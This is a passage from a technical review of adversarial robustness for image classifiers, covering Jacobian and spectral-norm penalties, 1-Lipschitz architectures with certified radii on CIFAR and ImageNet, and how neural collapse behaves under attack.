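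Other methods penalise the Jacobian of the whole network. In 2019, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida used its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the earlier toy Jacobian, with singular values 3 and 1, the squared Frobenius norm is 10 and the squared spectral norm is 9. The two can differ much more in a large network, because the Frobenius norm includes hundreds of directions that an attacker would not choose.

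*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares these penalties with one on the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of the longest row of the Jacobian. This norm is the most that an input change of length 1 can move any single output, and it equals $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$ for the toy map. Computing the full Jacobian of a deep network takes too much time and memory, so the method estimates the norm by multiplying the Jacobian by a few vectors. The paper reports that this penalty improved the accuracy and robustness of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and that it outperformed the other Jacobian penalties even when training updated it only once every few steps.

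### A penalty that stops at the feature space

Developers train many networks in two stages. They first train a feature map on a large dataset, then discard the last layer and train a new one for each task. If they don't know the later classes during the first stage, they can't use ordinary adversarial training for those classes. Yang and colleagues wanted a penalty that would make the features robust before anyone had chosen a last layer.

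Their bound on the adversarial distance suggests one. The distance from the features to the boundary depends on the last layer, but the spectral norm of the feature map's Jacobian does not. Yang and colleagues also tracked the features during ordinary training on MNIST and on the XOR problem, a toy task described below. The features became longer and pointed more directly away from the boundary without a penalty, so the team concentrated on the Jacobian.

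The bound contains the largest spectral norm anywhere within a radius $R$ of the picture. Searching that whole region at every training step would be too slow, so they first replace this maximum with the norm at the picture itself. For a fully connected network, the Jacobian at $x$ is

$$J(x) = D^{(L-1)}W^{(L-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

where each $D^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of that layer's activation functions. If no slope is larger than 1 in absolute value, the product bound from before applies:

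$$\|J(x)\|_2 \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}\big(W^{(l)}\big).$$

Finally, they replace the product with a sum of squares, which is easier to optimise. Their penalty is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}\big(W^{(l)}\big)^2.$$

It differs from Yoshida and Miyato's only in leaving out the last layer.

Replacing the maximum with a single point loses nothing, because the product does not depend on the input and so limits the Jacobian at every picture. Dividing the feature-space distance by the product would still give a certified radius, though usually a very small one. The condition on the slopes matters more. GELU, the activation function in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, has a maximum slope of about 1.13, so the product needs an extra factor of 1.13 for each layer that uses it. Transformers have a bigger problem. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot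 Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that standard self-attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so limiting the norms of a transformer's weight matrices does not bound its Jacobian in the same way.

Replacing the product with a sum still limits the product: if the squared norms of two layers add up to 2, the product of their norms cannot exceed 1. But the sum can also fall without changing the network's output. Suppose two successive ReLU layers have norms of 9 and 1. Dividing the first layer's weights and constants by 3 and multiplying the second layer's weights by 3 makes both norms 3 and leaves the output unchanged. The sum of squares falls from 82 to 18, while the product stays at 9. *S2O* (2026) uses the same property of ReLU networks to rescale layers without changing the function or the product of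 their norms.

Leaving the last layer out of the penalty creates a larger loophole, because that layer can undo any uniform rescaling of the features. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, dividing the hidden weights and constants by ten and multiplying the last layer's weights by ten would reduce the penalty by a factor of 100 without making the network any more robust. In Yang and colleagues' XOR experiment, the last layer's norm grew while the penalty kept the hidden layer's norm down. Weight decay can limit this compensation because it also acts on the last layer.

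Including the last layer closes this loophole but does not ensure robustness either. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains why for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. If training multiplies the combined weight matrix by some factor, the disturbance caused by an attack and the margin on clean data both change by that factor, so their ratio and the network's vulnerability stay the same. The training loss discourages shrinking the weights, since smaller scores mean less confident predictions. A penalty on all layers can therefore favour a large margin for a given product of norms, which is what the bound requires. But the derivation does not guarantee that training will find such a solution, so this has to be tested experimentally.

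### How loose the product can be

The penalty acts on each layer separately, while robustness depends on how the layers work together. Two matrices show how much this can matter:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each factor has a spectral norm of 3, so the bound on the product is 9, but the true norm is only 0.3 because each layer shrinks the direction that the other stretches. If both layers used the first matrix, their product would have diagonal entries of 9 and 0.01 and a true norm of 9. The penalty, which is the sum of squared norms, is 18 in both cases, although the second product stretches perturbations up to 30 times as much as the first.

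Researchers can miss this gap if they test only with random noise. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) measured how far the outputs of a synthetic network moved under small random perturbations. The movement stayed below the theoretical worst case and grew in proportion to perturbation size. The paper presents this as evidence that the bounds describe average behaviour. But the movement would stay below any valid upper bound, and any smooth function changes in proportion to a small enough perturbation.

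A loose penalty can also reduce accuracy, because it may shrink harmless layers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) tested a different spectral penalty at several strengths on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Stronger penalties reduced the product of the layer norms, as intended, but the strongest lowered accuracy even on the training data.

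### Finding the largest singular value

Computing every singular value of every layer at each training step would be slow, and the penalty uses only the largest. To find it, power iteration starts with any vector $v$ of length 1, multiplies it by $W$ and then by the transpose $W^\top$, and rescales the result to length 1. Each round enlarges the part of $v$ along the most stretched direction more than the rest, so $v$ turns towards that direction and the length of $Wv$ approaches the spectral norm. For the toy matrix with a norm of 3, starting from $(1,0)$, the estimate is 2.24 at first, 2.98 after one round and 3.00 after two.

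The same vectors give the gradient. If $v$ is the most stretched direction and $u$ is the direction of $Wv$, then

$$\frac{\partial \sigma_{\max}^2}{\partial W} = 2\,\sigma_{\max}\,u v^\top.$$

A small step against this gradient weakens the layer's response to $v$ without changing its response to directions perpendicular to $v$. Once the largest singular value falls to the second largest, the penalty begins to reduce both.

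Because weights change little from one update to the next, each computation can start from the previous $v$. Yang and colleagues ran one round after every update on MNIST, every 24 updates on CIFAR-10 and every 160 updates on ImageNet. In a test on convolutional networks, running it every 20 updates gave almost the same results as computing the exact value each time.

Convolutional layers are also linear maps, but their matrices can be enormous. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels corresponds to a 65,536 by 65,536 matrix. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the picture, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64, one for each spatial frequency. The layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among the blocks. This norm depends on the size of the picture, so Yang and colleagues recommend computing the penalty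 for the picture size used in testing.

### What the penalty achieved

Yang and colleagues estimated $\ell_2$ adversarial distances with the Tangent Attack, which needs only the predicted label. The attack adds random noise to a picture until the network misclassifies it, then searches along the line back to the original for the decision boundary. It tries small random changes there and averages those that produce a wrong label to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then uses this estimate to choose a better line to search. Yang and colleagues allowed 40 such rounds for each picture.

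They turned the penalty on only towards the end of training. The table compares its effects with those of training without any spectral penalty.

| Task | Network | When the penalty applied | Adversarial distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | One hidden layer, 8 neurons | Last 30% of training | Larger | All four points correct |
| MNIST | One hidden layer | Last 20% | Larger | Slightly lower |
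| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Last 20% | Larger | Higher |
| CIFAR-10, features learned without labels | ResNet18 | Last 10% | Slightly larger | Slightly higher |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Last third of pretraining | Substantially larger | 96% with and without |
| ImageNet, then three smaller datasets | ResNet50 | Last third of pretraining | About 10% larger | Up to 2% lower |

The XOR task has four points, at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. The closest points of opposite classes are 2 apart, so no classifier can give all four points an adversarial distance above 1. Over ten random starts, the representation-only penalty gave larger average distances than no penalty or a penalty on every layer, both with and without weight decay. At the same strength, the all-layer penalty mainly shrank the last layer and failed to control the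 hidden one, so the boundary hardly moved. The representation-only penalty also enlarged the regions around the four points in which the features respond weakly to small input changes.

The MNIST network's hidden layer has 2,000 neurons according to the main text but 784 according to the appendix. Again, penalising every layer except the last increased distances more than penalising all of them, and it reduced accuracy less. Yang and colleagues then discarded the last layer and fitted a new one to the fixed features, without any spectral penalty. The regularised features still gave larger distances, now with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the gain comes from the features themselves. Uniformly rescaling the features could not have produced it, because an attacker perturbs pixels.

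The advantage of leaving out the last layer nearly disappeared in the deeper ResNet18. The two penalties gave similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the representation-only version gave perhaps slightly larger distances to the boundary. That makes sense, since this version leaves out one of two layers in the small networks but only one of 18 in ResNet18. Both penalties mainly helped the pictures that had been closest to the boundary. This is encouraging, because the average distance could also have increased through gains on pictures that were already safe.

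To learn features without labels, Yang and colleagues used Barlow Twins, which trains a network to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same picture. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features. The most vulnerable pictures became somewhat harder to attack, but the average distance increased only a little. They consider this the more important of the method's weaknesses, because they designed the penalty for pretraining.

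Transfer from ImageNet gave better results. Of two ResNet50s trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10, the one trained with the penalty had substantially larger distances on 500 test images, averaged over ten runs. The benefit extended beyond CIFAR-10: on datasets of dog breeds, flowers and indoor scenes, average distances rose by about 10%, while accuracy fell by at most 2%.

However, applying a spectral penalty during the adaptation stage usually made the network less robust. So did batch spectral shrinkage, a method designed for adapting pretrained networks and included for comparison. Penalising the singular values during pretraining and then adapting the network without any penalty worked best. The derivation does not predict this, since the bound is the same at both stages. Lowering the value of the penalty evidently does not always increase the true adversarial distance, which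 is possible because the bound relating them is so loose.

Gains of about 10% are also small compared with the radii at which researchers usually test defences. In Brendel and colleagues' experiments with the Boundary Attack, the median perturbation that fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an $\ell_2$ size of roughly 0.13. A 10% increase would bring that to 0.14, while the usual test radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A network could improve by this much and still have almost no robust accuracy at that radius.

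The distances that Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan report cannot be compared directly with that radius. According to *Introduce rep-spectral*, the notes that accompany their code, the CIFAR-10 attack works on normalised pictures, whose values run from about −3 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, so the same perturbation has a larger measured size. In the transfer experiments, Yang and colleagues also enlarged the pictures from 32 to 224 pixels on each side. If every pixel becomes a block of 49 identical pixels, the $\ell_2$ size of a change grows by a factor of 7. These choices do not affect comparisons between networks tested in the same way.

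### The missing stronger tests

The Tangent Attack uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. But like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance. If 40 rounds come closer to the minimum on one network than on another, part of the measured difference between them is due to the attack. Running a gradient attack as well and keeping the smaller of the two perturbations for each picture would reduce this problem.

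A search found no test of the representation-only penalty under AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. Recent work on related penalties does not fill this gap. The 2025 comparison of Jacobian norms covers the whole network up to its scores. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) examines the stability of explanations of the network's predictions, using experiments with spectral regularisation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

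Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial training either, although they recommend doing so. They expect the penalty to need less computation, which is plausible because an occasional round of power iteration takes far less computation than the attacks that adversarial training runs at every update. But the penalty is useful only if it provides enough robustness by itself or adds to what adversarial training provides, and their experiments test neither.

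### A consistency loss as a spectral penalty

The Jacobian's largest singular value can also be penalised without using the loose product of layer norms. Zhao and colleagues trained a feature map for radio signals by finding a small change that disrupts its output strongly, then penalising the resulting movement of the features. For features of length 1, their loss equals half the squared distance between the clean and perturbed features. They prove that, in the worst case over all perturbations $r$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, it acts as a spectral penalty:

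$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \tfrac12\big\|\Phi(x+r)-\Phi(x)\big\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\sigma_{\max}\big(J(x)\big)^2.$$

This follows because a small input change $r$ moves the features by approximately $J(x)\,r$, whose length is at most $\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\max}$. With a norm of 3 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the features move by up to 0.3 and the loss is 0.045. The pair of matrices that cancel each other's stretching would have a loss of 0.00045, because the loss depends on their combined effect.

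Random perturbations would work much less well. The average squared movement of the features over random directions depends on the mean of the squared singular values, not on the largest one. Suppose a map from 784 pixels has one singular value of 3 and 783 of 0.1. The largest squared singular value is 9, but the mean of the squares is about 0.02, so training against random noise would hardly penalise the direction an attacker would use. Wang and colleagues' Siamese training has this weakness. Zhao and colleagues calculate that in 256 dimensions, at most about 1.2% of random perturbations have a cosine of 0.2 or more, in absolute value, with any given direction.

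The proof describes an idealised version of their method. It holds as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, but they trained with $\varepsilon=0.3$, where the feature map may already curve. Their search also looks for the change that most alters the signal's similarity to a set of stored examples. This is the change that moves the features furthest only if the similarities respond equally strongly to feature movements in all relevant directions, which the proof assumes. They also approximate the search with a single round of power iteration.

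On one benchmark, with a single labelled example per class at each noise level, their full method identified 43.84% of signals correctly. Setting the weight of the consistency loss to zero reduced this to 38.38%, so the loss helped with learning from few examples. Searching more accurately for the worst direction lowered accuracy, to 41.71% with two rounds of power iteration and 40.82% with five. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger perturbations push signals into other classes, in which case keeping the perturbed signals' features close to those of the originals would be a mistake. If the benefit came only from a smaller spectral norm, a better estimate of the worst direction should have helped.

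The experiments tested the trained network on signals with different amounts of noise but did not attack it, so the proof has no matching measurement of adversarial distance. A test on images would need adversarial training as a comparison, since adversarial training and the consistency loss both search for a harmful perturbation at each training step. The main difference is that the consistency loss penalises feature movement and needs no labels, so it could be used during pretraining.

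## Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound

A penalty discourages steep feature maps but does not rule them out. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), the training loss penalises an image network whenever the distance between its outputs for two nearby inputs is more than 0.032 times the distance between the inputs. After training on CIFAR-10, the network still exceeded this limit on 95% of the sampled pairs, with an average ratio of 0.081. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1 to 100 lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points.

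The alternative is to build the network from layers that cannot exceed the limit, whatever their weights. Every network that training can produce then has a known Lipschitz bound, which gives a certified radius for each image.

### Layers that cannot stretch

If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. Its Lipschitz constant is then at most 1, and researchers call it a 1-Lipschitz network.

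Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would achieve this, but it can make the network far too unresponsive. The two matrices in the earlier example, which cancel each other's stretching, each have a norm of 3, and dividing both by 3 leaves a product with a norm of only 0.033. Orthogonal matrices ($W^\top W = I$) avoid this problem because their product is also orthogonal. Luo and colleagues show how this extends to layers that change the number of dimensions. A layer with more outputs than inputs can preserve every length, while one with fewer outputs must lose some directions but need not lengthen any vector.

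ReLU is a poor choice of activation function for such networks. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a ReLU network must be linear if every weight matrix has a norm of at most 1 and the output has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. Such a network cannot compute even the absolute value $|x|$. The usual construction, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, uses two weight matrices of norm $\sqrt2$, and scaling them down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$.

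Their remedy is to sort the activations in small groups. With groups of two, this operation is called MaxMin, and it turns the pair $(a,b)$ into $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of the activation vector and of the gradient. A network with MaxMin can compute $|x|$ using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer turns $x$ into $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, MaxMin turns this into $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$, and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$.

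### Building an orthogonal layer

Ordinary gradient descent would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. One solution is to train a different matrix $V$, with no restrictions, and compute the orthogonal matrix from it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

$$W = I - 2P, \qquad P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

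The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$. It is symmetric, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so $P^2=P$. Therefore

$$W^\top W = (I-2P)^2 = I - 4P + 4P^2 = I.$$

Geometrically, the layer reverses the part of a vector that lies in the column space of $V$ and leaves the rest alone. For $V=(1,2)^\top$ the result is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

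whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular. Training can change $V$ to any other non-zero vector and $W$ will still be orthogonal.

$V$ must have fewer columns than rows, because an invertible square $V$ always gives $W=-I$ and the layer could not learn anything. A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because $W$ is always symmetric. For example, one layer cannot rotate the plane by 90 degrees, but two in a row can.

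For convolutions, Lai and colleagues take the Fourier transform, apply the formula to the small matrix at each spatial frequency, and transform the result back. All three steps preserve length. Their method also adds a border of zeros before the transform and usually crops it off afterwards. Cropping can reduce the output's length but never increase it.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids both the formula and the Fourier transform. It updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by another very close to the identity, and corrects the accumulated approximation errors once per pass through the training data. Its layers shift some channels by one pixel in each direction instead of applying convolutions. A shift only reorders values, so it preserves length. These operations require little enough computation to train networks with up to two billion weights.

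### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Suppose the map from pictures to class scores has Lipschitz constant $L$. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the list of scores by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $k$ is $z_y - z_k$, which is the product of the scores with a row containing 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. This row has length $\sqrt2$, so the lead can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The prediction cannot change as long as

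$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 0.3 and $L=1$, the certified radius is $0.3/\sqrt2\approx0.212$. This is above 36/255, or about 0.141, a common test radius for certified networks. Certifying an image at 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2. The other common radii, 72/255 and 108/255, require margins of about 0.4 and 0.6.

The certificate is a version of the earlier bound $d(x)/M_R$. If the rows of the last layer are perpendicular unit vectors, they are $\sqrt2$ apart, so $\text{margin}/\sqrt2$ is exactly the distance to the boundary in feature space. The Lipschitz constant replaces the local norm $M_R$, and because it holds everywhere, the bound no longer needs the condition on $R$.

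Computing the radius takes no more work than making the prediction. The radius guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts the images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius.

### Why the network needs a margin as well

A large margin alone does not make a network robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

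A Lipschitz bound without a margin is just as useless, because the certified radius is then close to zero. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show how the two interact by training CIFAR-10 networks with $L$ fixed at values from 1 to 128. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with all perturbations measured in $\ell_2$.

| Network | Clean | Certified at 0.141 | Under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
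|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 93.0 | No certificate | 0.3 |
| $L=1$ | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| $L=4$ | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| $L=16$ | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| $L=32$ | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| $L=128$ | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

Rescaling a finished network's scores doesn't change the certified radius, but the choice of $L$ matters during training because the loss depends on the absolute size of the scores. With two classes and $L=1$, a picture at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary can have a margin of at most 0.71, which means 67% confidence. Training therefore keeps favoring larger margins, even on pictures that are already safe, and the network fits the data poorly. With $L=128$, the margin can easily reach 5, which means 99.3% confidence. Increasing it further barely lowers the loss, although a margin of 5 certifies a radius of only 0.028.

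These results answer part of the main question. A network is robust if it limits how far its scores can move and also has a sufficient margin. For the certified pictures this is proven, so it does not depend on the quality of an attack. The constrained networks also did far better than the ordinary one under AutoAttack, without training on attacked pictures. Their architecture differs somewhat from the ordinary network's, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 to 50 percentage points. Adversarial training did even better, reaching 61.9% in the same test, but it provides no certificate.

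The evidence does not rescue the argument based on clean features alone, because these networks control the whole map from pixels to scores.

### The best certified accuracies

The next table shows the strongest results for BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, and LipNeXt, from Hu and colleagues. The extra data come from an image generator. Accuracies are in per cent, and radii are measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

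| Dataset | Network | Weights | Extra data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
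| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | Not reported |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy on all three datasets at 36/255, but much of the progress comes from larger networks and more data. On ImageNet, BRONet, trained with two million generated images, comes within half a percentage point of a LipNeXt with more than 20 times as many weights. At 108/255, the best CIFAR-10 result without extra data is still 49.0%, from AOL, a 2022 network with only 71.6% clean accuracy.

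Hu and colleagues also trained a network with two billion weights for a much larger radius of 1 on ImageNet. It certified 22.4% of pictures, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, but its clean accuracy was only 41.0%.

### The loss of clean accuracy

The most obvious objection to these networks is that they make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10 the gap has nearly closed, since the largest LipNeXt matches the 93% accuracy of Chiron and colleagues' ordinary ResNet18. But it needed 512 million weights and training on generated pictures, which would also benefit an ordinary network. On ImageNet, their 57% accuracy is still far below the 80% or more that ordinary classifiers achieve.

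The earlier result shows that a function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ can always classify separated classes correctly, so the constraint need not cause this loss on the training data. The difficulty is finding a function with a small Lipschitz constant that also works on new pictures.

Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every picture a large margin. Their theorem states that the average margin loss, which lies between 0 and 1, is at least the error rate minus a small correction and twice a measure of the network's complexity. But their upper bound on that complexity is proportional to the average norm of the input pictures, which is roughly 30 on CIFAR-10 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With $L=1$ and margins of around 1, using this upper bound makes the lower bound on the loss negative, so the theorem does not establish a limit in practice.

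Their experiments are more persuasive. No training picture had a margin above 2, even when they rewarded large margins more strongly. They then designed a loss that gives less weight to pictures with large margins, which leaves more capacity for the others. On CIFAR-100, replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with this one raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284 and slightly improved clean accuracy.

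More training data also raises certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points. Hu and colleagues found that even larger networks trained without generated images gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy.

### What these networks can represent

A second objection is that 1-Lipschitz layers might exclude useful functions, even some that are 1-Lipschitz. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting activations can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function, but Brau and colleagues point out that this proof does not carry over directly to $\ell_2$ distances.

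Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, closed this gap for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Their layers compute

$$x - \tau\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad 0\le\tau\le \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2},$$

and are always 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, $W=1$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, the layer computes $-|x|$, so ReLU is no longer an obstacle. Murari and colleagues proved that such networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region as closely as desired.

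Murari and colleagues report an extension to networks with several outputs, which classifiers need, although Brau and colleagues still describe this case as open. Using a separate network for each class avoids the question. Each score is then 1-Lipschitz, so the difference between two scores changes at most twice as fast as the input, and the certified radius is $\text{margin}/2$ instead of $\text{margin}/\sqrt2$. None of these theorems guarantees that training will find a good approximation, or that a good approximation will fit in a network of practical size.

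### Small radii and a single norm

The certified radii are small. A perturbation of size 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 0.65 on a 0–255 scale. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, the change is about 0.09.

Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound are often more robust than their certificates show. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a smaller BRONet trained on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 36/255, its certified accuracy was 69.9% and its accuracy under attack was 76.1%, so its true robust accuracy lies in a fairly narrow range. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, a much wider range that a better proof or a better attack could narrow.

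Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, is the usual way to certify larger radii on ImageNet. Its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, and Hu and colleagues estimate that it needs thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per picture.

The certificates above are also stated only for $\ell_2$ perturbations. They imply some protection against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, because changing each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values by at most $\varepsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ perturbation of at most $55.4\,\varepsilon$. BRONet's certified accuracy of 42.5% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255 therefore also holds for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 1.95/255. Methods designed for $\ell_\infty$ reach certified accuracies of up to 62.7% at 2/255.

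At the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the conversion would require an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74 and a margin of about 2.5, which is more than these networks achieve. BRONet's accuracy under AutoAttack at the $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 was 21.0%, while the best dedicated methods certified 35.3%. Those methods had a clean accuracy of only about 50%, compared with BRONet's 81.6%.

The method also works for norms other than $\ell_2$. Brau and colleagues give a general formula, which for $\ell_\infty$ becomes $\text{margin}/(2L)$, with $L$ measured in that norm. But the designer has to choose a norm before training, and an attacker can use perturbations that are small in a different norm.

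### Errors in the certifier

A guarantee proved for real numbers can also fail when a computer does the calculation. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable flaws in the code of one Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier guaranteed robustness for 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial images within that distance than the guarantee allowed.

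Power iteration is another source of error, because it approaches the spectral norm from below. In the earlier example, it first estimated a norm of 3 as 2.24. Using that estimate in the certificate would make the radius about a third too large. Methods that approach the norm from above do not overstate the radius in this way.

Orthogonal layers do not need such an estimate, but they must be orthogonal in practice. Lai and colleagues found that an earlier construction called LOT could converge to non-orthogonal matrices, even after 50 iterations. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save computation, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid also depends on rounding errors during training.

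## Keeping the classes apart in feature space

A Lipschitz bound protects a network only if its classes are also far enough apart. Several groups have worked on separation alone, using training losses that gather the features of each class into a compact cluster and push the clusters apart, so that an attack must move the features further. These losses add little computation and do not require adversarial images. The earlier one-dimensional example shows that separating clean features can leave a network as fragile as before, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in real networks.

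### Neural collapse

Ordinary training already separates the classes if it continues for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this process neural collapse. As described earlier, the features of each class gather around a single point, and these points spread apart. Let $\mu_c$ be the average for class $c$, measured from the average of all the features. With $C$ classes, these vectors approach equal lengths and equal angles, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches

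$$-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from its center, and ten classes end up 96.4 degrees apart. The network then predicts the class whose average is nearest to the input's features.

This arrangement makes the smallest angle between equally long vectors as large as possible. If each of the $C$ class averages is at distance $R$ from the centre, any two are $R\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$ apart, and the decision boundary lies halfway between them. For ten classes, the margin in feature space is about $0.75R$. Collapse therefore looks like an ideal defence, and Papyan and colleagues originally suggested that it helps networks resist attacks.

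One difficulty is that attackers usually target pictures the network was not trained on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that a network whose features had collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training pictures did not show the same collapse on test pictures. In several settings, networks that collapsed more in training performed worse on test data.

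### What an attack does to collapsed features

Neural collapse does not protect a network from adversarial attacks, even on its training images. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for the features to collapse. Attacking the training images with ten steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the collapse.

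On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues found that the attacked features moved into the clusters of other classes instead of scattering into the empty space between them, which they call "cluster leaping". When they grouped the attacked features by the label the network now predicted, each group's average pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's clean average. The attack had only tried to raise the loss on the correct class, so nothing required it to move features all the way to another class's average direction.

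They also ran an attack that pushed every picture of one class towards the next class in the list, and it succeeded every time. The attacked pictures again formed evenly spaced groups, but they were more spread out than the clean groups and lay at different distances from the centre. A small change to the pixels had moved the features across the widest gap the arrangement allows, so the feature maps of these networks must be very steep in some directions.

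With adversarial training, by contrast, clean and attacked training pictures both collapsed around the same class averages, though the attacked features were less tightly clustered. But Su and colleagues found that TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, produced robust networks whose features remained roughly ten times less collapsed by the study's measures. These features did not approach the evenly spaced arrangement, even after both parts of the loss had approached zero. Collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

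The damage in ordinary networks seems to build up layer by layer. In the early layers, attacked pictures were as tightly clustered as clean ones, and a classifier that picked the nearest class average still labelled about 40% of the attacked pictures correctly. This figure is not a robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network's final output rather than this classifier. But it supports the earlier suggestion that attacks leave much of the early activity intact and redirect it later.

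### Forcing the classes apart

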